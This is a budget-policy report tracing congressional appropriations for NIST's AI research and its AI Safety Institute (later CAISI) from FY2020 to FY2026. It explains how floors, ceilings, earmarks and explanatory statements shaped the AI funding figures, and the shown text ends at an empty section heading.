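# Congressional appropriations for NIST's AI research and safety work, fiscal years 2020 to 2026

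## How does Congress fund NIST's AI work, and where do the figures come from?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a laboratory agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its main work is still measurement. Its staff work out how to measure things reliably, develop test methods and help industry agree on technical standards. The agency had about 3,000 employees and 3,500 visiting researchers, according to *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (Sargent, 2022), an overview written for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research staff of Congress.

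Buyers, developers and regulators need agreed tests to compare AI systems. Two firms may each advertise an accurate face recognition system, but the claims mean little until someone defines what counts as an error and tests both systems the same way on the same images. Congress directed NIST in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to support measurement research on biometric systems, including face recognition, and to continue supporting AI development generally. NIST also wrote the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI).

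NIST's AI work has no line of its own in the annual appropriations acts. The AI figures come from the documents that accompany those acts, and the wording attached to each figure matters as much as the amount.

### Authorisation is not money

Congress uses one kind of law, an authorisation, to set up a federal programme and sometimes name a spending level for it, and another, an appropriation, to let the agency spend. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act authorised $1,199.4 million for NIST's laboratory account in fiscal year (FY) 2026, which runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, but this authorisation did not provide any money. In 2007 and 2010, Congress authorised increases towards doubling NIST's laboratory and construction budgets but then, as Sargent recounts, appropriated less than those increases required.

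In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill is enacted, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

### One year's money, step by step

Congress funds NIST through the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, one of the twelve regular spending bills. Dates and totals for the whole FY2026 bill come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) unless another source is cited.

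1. **President's request.** The administration asked for $67.4 billion for all CJS agencies, 18.2% below FY2025. By the account of the Senate Appropriations Committee, the request would have cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million.
2. **Senate committee.** The committee approved its own version on 17 July 2025 and explained it in a report, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025). A summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee gave $1.605 billion for NIST, including $1 billion for research.
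3. **House committee.** House appropriators approved a smaller bill on 10 September. Their report, the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), followed two days later.
4. **Final act.** The fiscal year opened with no CJS act in place, and a record-long government shutdown followed. Negotiators released a compromise on 5 January 2026. The House passed it by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, a budget analyst's summary, records. President Trump signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the year it paid for.
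5. **Explanatory statement.** Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, submitted a text setting out how Congress wanted the money divided. The AI sums are in this text.
6. **Spending plan.** Section 528 of the act gave the Department of Commerce 45 days, to 9 March 2026, to send the appropriations committees a spending plan signed by the head of the department.

When a fiscal year starts without a regular appropriations act, Congress can keep agencies open with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly repeats the previous year's funding level. These laws usually cover weeks or months, but one covered all of FY2025.

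Here, "explanatory statement" means the statement that accompanies a final act. The Senate committee has also used that title for the text accompanying its own draft bill, which records only that committee's position. An example is the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

### Three accounts and no AI line

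Congress funds NIST through three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories, which do the AI work. Industrial Technology Services supports manufacturers through outside centres and institutes. Construction of Research Facilities pays for buildings and repairs. The FY2026 amounts below come from the act, printed in the Congressional Record as *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). Earmarks are sums that Congress assigns to named outside projects.

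| Account | FY2026 appropriation ($ million) | Earmarks ($ million) | Remainder ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services | 1,249.2 | 405.3 | 843.9 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | none | 212.0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 385.9 | 257.9 | 128.0 |
| Total | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 1,183.9 |

The act's STRS paragraph contains a single sum for the account, a pointer to the table of earmarks, a limit on transfers to another fund, a $5,000 cap on official receptions and permission to provide local transport for summer research students. It does not mention artificial intelligence. Congress specified AI amounts only in the explanatory statement, where it directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding its AI efforts through CAISI, both as quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

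STRS money also remains available "until expended", so NIST can spend part of one year's appropriation in a later year. A figure for FY2026 is the amount Congress provided for that year, which may differ from what NIST spent that year.

### How far the accompanying text binds NIST

Under section 4 of the act, the explanatory statement has the same effect on "the allocation of funds and implementation" as the joint statement of a conference committee, the House and Senate panel that traditionally settles differences between two versions of a bill. This makes the statement the authoritative guide to what Congress intended, but it does not make every sentence in it law. The American Institute of Physics made a similar distinction in *House Appropriations Report Language* (1996), which described a House committee report that covered NIST's laboratories as "not having the force of law".

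The best evidence for the distinction is in the FY2026 act, where Congress did set some minimums by law. The act itself requires the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, to spend "not less than $16,400,000" on enforcing trade duties against China. For NASA's science programmes, it requires NASA to spend at least the amount listed for each purpose in the statement's table. NIST's paragraph has a comparable clause for earmarks and bans moving their money to any other purpose, but it has no such clause for AI. Outside projects in the earmark table therefore have a firmer legal claim to STRS money than NIST's own AI programme does.

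Section 505 still limits NIST's freedom to disregard the AI figure. It requires agencies to notify both appropriations committees 30 days before reprogramming money (shifting it between activities) in certain cases, including when they cut a "program, project, or activity" by 5%. If the AI work counts as one, a cut of $2.75 million from a $55 million level would require notice. Federal Budget IQ reports that the accompanying text is stricter and requires the committees' approval before any reduction to listed activities, while the law itself requires only notice. The difference may be small in practice, since the same committees receive the spending plan and then write NIST's next bill.

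The House and Senate committee reports still apply after the final act passes. The National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), a set of excerpts, reproduces the opening of the FY2026 statement, in which the negotiators gave the language of those reports "the same weight" as their own unless the statement or the act specifically says otherwise. COSSA, a consortium of social science associations, interprets the reports the same way in its *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). A complete list of one year's AI directions can therefore require the act, the statement and both committee reports, and a figure in a committee report stands only if the negotiators did not replace it.

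### Floors, ceilings and increases

Congress has three common ways of attaching a number to an activity, and they are easy to mix up in a table.

- **A floor** ("no less than $55 million") is a minimum. NIST follows the direction if it spends $55 million or $70 million, and falls short of it at $50 million.
- **A ceiling** ("up to $10 million") is a maximum. NIST stays within it at $10 million, at $2 million and at zero, so the phrase guarantees the recipient nothing.
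- **An increase** ("$8 million above the previous year", to take an invented figure) is a change from a base. The total is unknown unless the base is public, and the base may be either what Congress directed the year before or what NIST actually spent.

Treating the hypothetical $8 million increase as all of NIST's AI funding would understate the total by the amount of the existing programme. Adding up funding ceilings as if NIST had received the full amounts would overstate it. A year-by-year series of AI funding is reliable only if each entry keeps its original wording.

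### What earmarks do to the STRS total

The FY2026 act gives NIST's Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) account $1,249,239,000. Of this, $405,331,366 goes to earmarks, which leaves $843,907,634 for everything else. The $55 million floor for AI is 4.4% of the full sum and 6.5% of the remainder. The 6.5% figure better shows the minimum share of its own research money that NIST must put into AI, because NIST cannot move earmark money into its AI work.

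Official summaries do not always separate earmarks from NIST's own research funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee described the final bill as investing $1.25 billion "to spur research advances" in fields such as AI and quantum information science, but almost a third of that sum is earmarks, which pay for outside projects rather than NIST's laboratories. Some of those projects may well be good research, since recipients must be non-profit bodies whose projects have a clear link to NIST's mission.

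Earmarks also distort comparisons between years. Congress dropped them from the FY2025 stopgap and brought them back on a larger scale in FY2026. The Congressional Research Service reports a cut to STRS in FY2025 equal to the previous year's earmarks, and the FY2024 and FY2025 figures below are derived from that cut.

| Fiscal year | STRS total ($ million) | Earmarks ($ million) | Remainder ($ million) |
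|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,080 | 223 | 857 |
| 2025 | 857 | none | 857 |
| 2026 | 1,249 | 405 | 844 |

Total STRS funding fell by a fifth in FY2025 and then grew by 46% in FY2026. The remainder did not change in FY2025 and fell by about 1.5% in FY2026. The FY2026 total is 4% above the $1,199.4 million authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, but the remainder is 30% below it.

It also changes how large the next proposed cut appears. The administration has requested $729.2 million for STRS in FY2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That is 42% below the FY2026 total but 14% below the remainder, and the 14% cut is the one that would affect NIST's laboratories.

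### What the CRS reports can and cannot supply

Sargent's overview, the natural starting point for NIST's budget, covers the agency's history, explains its three accounts and gives the requested and enacted amounts for each from FY2003 to FY2022. It also tracks selected programmes, such as the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. It lists AI among the activities that Congress authorised in 2022 but gives no yearly figure for it. The latest version found is dated 26 September 2022, before Congress had settled the FY2023 appropriation, and a public archive of CRS reports still carried that version in January 2026.

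The table of authorisations and appropriations in Sargent's report lists NIST's total for FY2022 as $1,034.5 million, but the text gives $1,230.1 million. The text is right, because the three accounts in the same table ($850.0 million, $174.5 million and $205.6 million) add up to $1,230.1 million. The wrong figure looks like the total for FY2021, since Sargent also writes that funding rose by $195.6 million in FY2022, and subtracting that rise gives $1,034.5 million. The report also has a smaller error in its summary, which gives the authorised growth of the laboratory account from FY2022 to FY2027 as 41.0% instead of the correct 51.0% given in the body.

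CRS's yearly reports on the CJS bill give the account figures for later years. The FY2026 edition, updated on 25 February 2026, has a historical table for FY2016 to FY2025, and the table in the FY2027 edition of 30 April 2026 covers FY2017 to FY2026. Both tables count only new appropriations and don't subtract later cancellations of unspent balances. They break funding down only by account and a few large programmes, so they show how much STRS received in a given year but not how much of it was for AI. The AI figures have to come from the explanatory statements and committee reports.

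## What did Congress provide for trustworthy AI from FY2020 to FY2023?

Congress raised NIST's AI funding from about $24 million in FY2020 to at least $31 million in FY2022. It set no separate sum for trustworthy AI, NIST's term for its work on making AI systems reliable and testing whether they are. Congress's directions covered AI research as a whole, and NIST decided how to divide the money. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, also had no dedicated funding.

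The AI directions below come from the final explanatory statements, except for FY2023, where the AI figure is a House committee proposal.

| Fiscal year | AI direction | Implied AI total ($ million) | STRS total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $8 million above FY2019 | 23.9 (derived) | 754 |
| 2021 | At least $6.5 million above FY2020 | 30.4 (derived) | 788 |
| 2022 | At least $31 million | 31.0 (floor) | 850 |
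| 2023 | House proposal: at least $9 million above FY2022 | 40.0 (derived, proposal only) | 953 |

### FY2020: $8 million more

For FY2020, the Trump administration requested $611.7 million for STRS, NIST's laboratory account, a cut of $112.8 million, according to NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2020*. The full request would have cut NIST's total budget by 30%. Schwarber (2019), a policy analyst at the American Institute of Physics (AIP), noted that AI was one of the areas the administration protected.

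Both appropriations committees rejected the cut. The House committee proposed $751 million for STRS and $4 million more for AI than in FY2019, with no instruction on how to use the AI increase. The Senate committee proposed $753.5 million for STRS and $8 million more for AI. It also instructed NIST to develop resources that government, companies and universities could use "to train and test systems, model AI behavior, and compare systems".

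In the final statement, printed in the Congressional Record (2019), negotiators adopted both committees' language and the Senate's $8 million, and set STRS at $754 million. The AI increase matched NIST's request, according to AIP's *Final FY20 Appropriations* (2020). Overall, Congress gave NIST's laboratories $142 million more than the administration wanted that year.

NIST set out how it would divide the $8 million in NIST's *FY 2020 Appropriations and FY2021 President's Budget Request*, a slide presentation:

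- **$3 million for trustworthy AI.** NIST would define the technical requirements of trustworthy AI and develop new ways to measure and test it.
- **$3 million for validated data.** This would support AI in particular fields, such as synthetic biology, advanced materials, manufacturing and the sharing of radio spectrum.
- **$2 million for AI hardware.** The work included neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain) and methods for testing AI hardware.

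NIST labeled three-eighths of the new money as funding for trustworthy AI. This figure doesn't show how NIST divided the AI money it already had.

The negotiators also adopted the Senate committee's language on the Facial Recognition Vendor Test, in which NIST assesses the quality of developers' face recognition systems. The committee wanted NIST to meet growing demand for the test and to include more diverse people and settings in the test data. It did not specify an amount for this work.

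### FY2021: a large request and a smaller increase

For FY2021, the administration requested $25 million more for AI measurement tools and testbeds (controlled set-ups for trying out systems), which NIST said would bring its AI funding to $48.9 million. The administration also proposed cutting STRS, NIST's laboratory account, by $102 million to $652 million, a 13.5% reduction by Sargent's calculation. AI's share of the account would have risen from about 3% to 7.5%, and NIST would have lost 391 positions.

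The House Appropriations Committee proposed $789 million for STRS and at least $10 million more for AI. The Senate committee never formally submitted a report. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2021 Appropriations* (2020) records that the Senate committee released draft bills and explanatory statements in November 2020. Negotiators used some of that draft language in the final text.

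Congress settled on $788 million for STRS and "no less than $6,500,000 above the fiscal year 2020 level" for AI, according to the statement printed in the Congressional Record (2020). The STRS amount was $136 million more than the administration had requested, but the minimum for AI was about $18.5 million less.

The AI increase was small, but little money was available for new work. STRS grew by $34 million, of which $16.35 million went to "adjustments to base", meaning changes in the cost of existing activities, leaving $17.65 million. The minimum increases for AI and quantum information science were $6.5 million each, for a total of $13 million, or almost three-quarters of the remaining money.

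NIST had not reported its FY2020 AI level, the base for this increase, in its latest budget justification, as Schwarber (2021), in *Final FY21 Appropriations*, noted. The administration's request allows an estimate:

- **FY2020, derived:** $48.9 million requested in total, minus the $25.0 million increase, leaves $23.9 million.
- **FY2021, derived:** $23.9 million plus the minimum increase of $6.5 million gives $30.4 million.

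Congress specified neither total in its directions to NIST. The calculation assumes that NIST measured the $25 million from its FY2020 level and counted the same activities as AI in both figures. If NIST first adjusted the base for rising costs, the true FY2020 level would be slightly lower. *NIST Budget* (Ambrose, 2022), an article for AIP's science policy news service, supports the estimate by describing the FY2022 minimum of $31 million as roughly level with then-current funding.

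Subtracting the $8 million increase from the FY2020 figure of $23.9 million gives about $15.9 million for FY2019, so NIST's AI budget roughly doubled between FY2019 and FY2022. Nearly all of that growth came in the first two years.

### FY2022: a total instead of an increase

For FY2022, the Biden administration wanted to raise NIST's base budget by around 40%, to nearly $1.5 billion. Congress gave the agency a large increase, but most of it went to earmarks. The Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) account received $850 million, including $37.6 million earmarked for outside projects. Ambrose calculated that without those projects, the account grew by $24 million, or 3%, to $812 million.

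The explanatory statement for the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022* sets its own funding levels for STRS programmes instead of adopting the House's. It provides "no less than $31,000,000" for NIST's AI "research and measurement science efforts". This is the first direction in the series to state a total, which is only $0.6 million above the derived FY2021 level.

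Congress expanded NIST's AI tasks faster than its AI funding. It repeated the FY2020 instruction to develop resources for training, testing and comparing AI systems, and again encouraged NIST to meet the demand for face recognition tests, this time explicitly "within funding provided". NIST also had to continue work on the risk framework. Quantum information science, the other field that Congress had favoured in FY2020 and FY2021, was to receive at least $49 million, more than 1.5 times the amount for AI.

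### FY2023: the House committee's $9 million

The administration requested $975 million for STRS in FY2023 and a $15 million increase for AI. NIST planned to set up testbeds for "regular benchmarking and evaluation of AI systems" (quoted in Ambrose) and expand research on trustworthiness. The increase would have brought AI funding to about $46 million if added to the FY2022 floor, still less than the $48.9 million the Trump administration sought two years earlier.

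The House Appropriations Committee proposed $953 million for STRS and at least $9 million more for AI, which implies an AI total of about $40 million. It encouraged NIST to find ways to measure and manage algorithmic bias, and to advise organisations on how to test an algorithm for bias before adopting it, but named no sum for this work. The committee also proposed at least $9.5 million for NIST's part in setting standards for critical and emerging technologies. It did not divide that money by technology, so none of it can safely be added to the AI total.

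The final act, Public Law 117-328, also gave STRS $953 million. The $9 million for AI is less certain because it became Congress's direction only if the negotiators left it in place in the act's explanatory statement. The $40 million is therefore a proposal, and FY2023 has no confirmed AI figure to compare with the $31 million for FY2022.

### How NIST came to write the AI Risk Management Framework

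In a 2019 executive order, President Trump told NIST to plan the federal government's role in developing technical standards for AI (Schwarber, 2020, *FY21 Budget Outlook*). NIST responded with a plan called *U.S. Leadership in AI*. In its FY2021 report, the House Appropriations Committee praised the plan and told NIST to work with outside groups on the next step, a framework for managing the risks of AI systems.

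The committee also said NIST should pay for this work from "within the increase provided for AI", which the committee had proposed to set at $10 million or more. NIST would therefore have had to fund both the framework and its additional AI research from the same increase.

The House committee had asked NIST to set up a process to identify the steps needed to develop a framework. Congress went further in the final FY2021 statement, directing NIST to set up a "multi-stakeholder process" for developing the framework itself, which it called the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had 180 days to establish how it would consult outside groups during the work, which Congress expected to take several years. The negotiators reduced the minimum AI increase to $6.5 million and named no amount for the framework.

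Congress then put the framework into permanent law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. It was part of that year's defence authorisation act and, according to the U.S. Code, became law on 1 January 2021, eleven days after the FY2021 statement appeared in the Congressional Record.

In the FY2022 statement, Congress gave NIST 180 days to report on its consultations and say when it would finish a first version of the framework. In its FY2023 report, the House Appropriations Committee reminded NIST of the original direction and asked for an update "as soon as is practicable". NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the act's two-year deadline.

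Congress named no sum for the framework in the FY2021 or FY2022 statement, and the House committee named none in its FY2023 report, though appropriators often set amounts for narrow projects. In the FY2021 statement, they gave NIST at least $2 million to develop a test for pyrrhotite, a mineral that can crack concrete foundations, and at least $1.25 million for the cybersecurity of genomic data. NIST had to fund the framework from its general AI money or from elsewhere in its laboratory budget, and the directions do not include its cost.

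### Less than half of what Congress had authorised

The National AI Initiative Act also authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in FY2021, rising by about a tenth each year to $93.7 million in FY2025, for a five-year total of about $391 million. These amounts cover all the AI work the act assigned to NIST, including the framework, with no part reserved for the framework alone.

| Fiscal year | Authorised for NIST's AI work ($ million) | AI level ($ million) | Share of authorised sum |
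|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.0 | 30.4 (derived) | 48% |
| 2022 | 70.4 | 31.0 (floor) | 44% |
| 2023 | 77.4 | 40.0 (House proposal) | 52% |

The shares are approximate because NIST could have spent more than the minimum AI levels, and the activities it counted as AI may not exactly match those the act covers. But NIST would have needed to spend more than twice the minimum in both FY2021 and FY2022 to reach the authorised amounts.

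The FY2021 comparison is also a little unfair to the appropriators, who settled that year's funding before the act became law. The act was already law when they set FY2022 funding, but the AI level rose by only about $0.6 million that year, while the authorised amount rose by $6.4 million. The appropriators were not solely responsible for the gap, since the administration requested only about $46 million for FY2023, or 59% of the authorised amount.

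The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, authorised yearly totals for the whole STRS account, rising from $979.1 million in FY2023 to about $1.28 billion in FY2027, but added no separate sum for AI. Congress provided $953 million for FY2023, within 3% of the authorised total, though some of it again went to earmarks. NIST's laboratory account thus came much closer to its authorised level than the AI programme had a year earlier.

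## How was the AI Safety Institute paid for in FY2024 and FY2025?

In FY2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million of its existing budget on the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In FY2025, Congress set no amount for the institute. The institute also won $10 million from a separate federal technology fund. The Biden administration requested an additional $47.7 million for NIST's AI work in FY2025, including the institute, but Congress did not provide it.

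### An institute without an appropriation

The Department of Commerce announced the institute on 1 November 2023, according to Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023). It would sit within NIST and lead the government's work on evaluating the safety of advanced AI systems. It was also part of the department's plan to carry out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which gave NIST much of the guidance to write.

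FY2024 had begun a month earlier, and Congress had not yet passed a CJS bill. House and Senate appropriators had drafted their versions in July 2023, before the institute existed. A tracker by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, lists $15 million for NIST's AI standards and risk framework in the House version and no amount in the Senate version.

On 5 January 2024, four senators asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million to set up the institute. They were Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. They wanted the money to come from the FY2024 CJS bill or any other suitable source (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation*, 2024). They argued that the United States needed to fund NIST's research to keep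 a leading role in setting international AI safety standards.

In their letter, Young, Heinrich and colleagues described what they understood NIST would do with the money. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* quotes further details:

- **Staff.** NIST would hire experts in evaluating AI capabilities and in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.
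- **Testing environments.** NIST would speed up its existing work on them.
- **Joint research.** A new Joint Research Center would develop better ways to evaluate AI systems and study AI safety.
- **The institute's consortium.** NIST would coordinate the companies and other organisations taking part in the institute's work.

### What "up to $10,000,000" provided

In March 2024, Congress addressed the institute's funding in its final statement for FY2024, printed in the Congressional Record as *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024). The statement reads "Within the funds provided, up to $10,000,000 is available" for establishing a US AI Safety Institute. This limited how much NIST could use from the money Congress had already provided, and added no new money.

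In the preceding sentence, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than the fiscal year 2023 enacted level" that year on AI research and measurement science and on its duties under the executive order. Congress therefore added the executive order and the institute to NIST's AI work without raising the minimum.

It is less clear which existing money the institute was to use. The sentence is in the AI paragraph, so "the funds provided" most naturally means NIST's AI funds. NIST took a broader view. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a June 2024 presentation, described the $10 million as a "reprogramming" of base STRS funding, the $857 million that paid for all of NIST's laboratory research.

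Szakal did not identify which programmes the $10 million came from. If all of it came out of the AI minimum, less would be left for NIST's other AI work, but if it came from other laboratory programmes, total AI spending could rise.

The statement gives no dollar figure for the FY2023 AI level. The best guide is NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress*, which lists an existing AI programme of $35.0 million and 28 positions. NIST prepared it while a continuing resolution held its funding at FY2023 levels. The $35.0 million is $4 million above the FY2022 minimum but $5 million below the total implied by the House committee's FY2023 proposal. Congress may have given NIST less for AI in FY2023 than the House committee wanted, or NIST may have counted its AI activities differently.

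On that base, a $10 million institute would have used up to 29% of NIST's AI money under the narrow reading, leaving about $25 million for other AI work. Under the broad reading, NIST's AI spending could have reached about $45 million.

AI still got better terms than most of NIST's research. Congress funded the programmes named in the Senate report "up to" their FY2023 levels unless it specified otherwise, and it set similar ceilings for cybersecurity and privacy work. But it set minimum funding levels for AI and for NIST's work on standards for critical and emerging technologies. In that standards work, Congress encouraged NIST to increase its support for AI and three other fields.

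The institute's supporters in the Senate made the provision sound more generous than it was. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* said the four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding", omitting the words "up to". Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, included "up to" but called the money a "strong down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Neither announcement mentioned that NIST would have to take the money from its existing budget.

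### A smaller budget to take it from

NIST's Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) budget rose by 13% to $1,080 million in FY2024, but the amount left after earmarks fell. The table uses the figures Szakal presented.

| Part of NIST's budget | FY2023 ($ million) | FY2024 ($ million) | Change ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRS: NIST's own research | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 |
| STRS: earmarks | 62.5 | 222.8 | +160.3 |
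| Construction: NIST's own facilities | 130.0 | 87.8 | −42.2 |
| Construction: earmarks | 332.3 | 80.2 | −252.1 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −167.3 |

Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget fell by $75.5 million, or 6%, and its research money fell by 3.7%. If NIST spent the full $10 million on the institute, it had about $847 million left for the rest of its research, 4.9% less than in FY2023.

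NIST Director Laurie Locascio told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that, after the FY2024 cut, the agency had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, praised NIST's AI work but worried that its new duties "may end up taking focus away from core NIST programs". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, was more concerned about the agency's decaying buildings.

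Locascio blamed the strain on the reduced budget as a whole. The institute's funding accounts for only part of it, since its $10 million maximum was less than a third of the $33.3 million that Congress cut from NIST's research. But the hiring freeze was a poor start for the institute, because its supporters had listed new staff as the first use of the money.

For FY2024, the House majority proposed cutting NIST's total funding by $150.3 million from its FY2023 level. The House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* argued that federal spending had grown unsustainably and that many agencies should return to FY2022 levels or lower.

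Despite that cut, the committee proposed $66.9 million more for the research account, STRS, than in FY2023, which was $25 million more than the administration had requested. It also proposed $25 million more for Industrial Technology Services. Construction would therefore have had to fall by about $242 million. Much of the FY2023 construction money was earmarks, so not all of that reduction would have come from NIST's own buildings.

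### The Technology Modernization Fund award

In July 2024 the institute won $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is separate from NIST's budget. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies update their technology. It added $1 billion in 2021, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. A board of government technology leaders oversees the fund.

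GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) lists $13.8 million in investments. The Department of Commerce received $10 million, all for the institute, and the Department of Energy received the other $3.8 million to upgrade a data system for nuclear emergencies.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which announced the award, justified it by the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before deploying them, and the institute would build evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, and issue guidance. Locascio said the money would "build the foundation of the newly established AI Safety Institute".

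The award and the FY2024 ceiling total $20 million, but this is a maximum and does not show what the institute spent. The fund pays out its awards in stages. The award is not one of NIST's appropriations, because Congress had given the money to the fund and did not choose the institute as a recipient.

### The FY2025 request for $47.7 million more

The Biden administration's FY2025 request would have raised funding for NIST's AI programme from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and increased its positions from 28 to 72. The requested funding was 88% of the $93.7 million that the National AI Initiative Act authorised for that year.

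The $47.7 million request covered both the institute and other AI work at NIST, and NIST did not say how much would go to each. The institute would work with companies, universities and civil society groups on guidelines, benchmarks and ways to evaluate and reduce dangerous capabilities. NIST would also expand its wider AI research, begin building testing infrastructure, and help organisations use the AI RMF.

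By NIST's breakdown, $27.5 million of the increase, or 58%, would have gone to research contracts and grants for work outside the agency, and about $5.7 million to salaries and benefits. The 44 new positions included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. The rest were programme managers and support staff.

With the increase, NIST's performance target was to evaluate three benchmarks on new AI testbeds in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029. Without it, NIST expected to evaluate none in any year.

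More than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups supported the request in a letter to the leading appropriators in both chambers on 23 April 2024. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) led the effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation, BSA, the Center for AI Safety and Public Knowledge. The signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. They argued that NIST needed the money to keep the country's technological lead and warned that the FY2024 cuts could jeopardise responsible AI development.

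The House Appropriations Committee did not commit to the increase. Its July 2024 report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025*, supported AI research "within NIST's core mission objectives" but gave no amount and did not name the institute in its directions to NIST. The committee did offer "up to the request" for research on critical and emerging technologies, and NIST could perhaps have used some of that money for AI.

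The committee encouraged NIST to do the kind of work the institute did: to continue evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to research ways of detecting AI-generated audio.

The committee described its STRS proposal of $1,003 million as $28 million above the request. But the proposal included $245.7 million for outside projects, for which the administration had requested nothing. That left $757.3 million for NIST's own research, 22% less than the administration wanted and 12% less than in FY2024. A $47.7 million increase for AI would have been hard to fit within that amount.

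| | FY2024 final | FY2025 request | FY2025 House committee | FY2025 final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRS total ($ million) | 1,080.0 | 975.0 | 1,003.0 | 857.2 |
| Outside projects ($ million) | 222.8 | none | 245.7 | none |
| NIST's own research ($ million) | 857.2 | 975.0 | 757.3 | 857.2 |
| AI direction | At least the FY2023 level | $82.7 million in total | Support, no amount | None |
| Institute | Up to $10 million | Included in the AI total | Not named | None |

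### What the full-year continuing resolution did

Congress did not pass a regular CJS act for FY2025. In March 2025, President Trump signed Public Law 119-4, a continuing resolution that extended FY2024 funding, without the earmarks, through September. The request for an additional $47.7 million lapsed with the rest of that year's proposals.

The FY2025 continuing resolution came without the detailed directions normally given in an explanatory statement, according to the American Educational Research Association's article *FY 2025 Wraps Up with Full-Year Continuing Resolution* (2025). Congress kept funding at the FY2024 level but did not restate the minimum for AI or the maximum for the institute. The FY2024 statement was still the latest detailed account of what Congress wanted, but NIST had more freedom to decide how much to spend on AI.

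NIST chose to put $10.0 million of its base STRS funding into AI and $8.0 million into quantum information science, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2025 presentation (Szakal, 2025). The planned AI work, which covered research, test methods, technical guidance, standards and help with using frameworks, closely followed the FY2025 request. But the $10.0 million was about a fifth of the requested increase.

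Szakal did not say whether the $10.0 million was part of NIST's existing AI programme or an addition to it. The quantum figure suggests it was an addition. NIST's FY2025 request listed an existing quantum programme of $54.0 million, so the $8.0 million for quantum is very unlikely to have been all of its quantum spending. The $10.0 million probably wasn't all of NIST's AI spending either, so it is not a reliable FY2025 AI total.

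The plan also listed no separate amount for the institute. A year earlier, Szakal had presented a $10 million reprogramming specifically to launch it. The 2025 presentation lists the same sum under the general heading of AI, so it does not show how much went to the institute.

By May 2025, NIST had also lost about 420 employees through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff. Szakal did not say how many of them had worked on AI.

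That same month, supporters of the institute asked House appropriators for the $47.7 million again, this time for FY2026, in a letter published by Public Knowledge (2025).

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives some idea of the institute's size. It describes a proposal to increase funding for CAISI, the institute's successor, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in FY2027. It does not specify which year the $11.0 million was for, so the figure cannot be used as the FY2025 amount, but it is only $1 million above the maximum that Congress set for the institute in FY2024.

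## What has Congress provided since the institute became CAISI?

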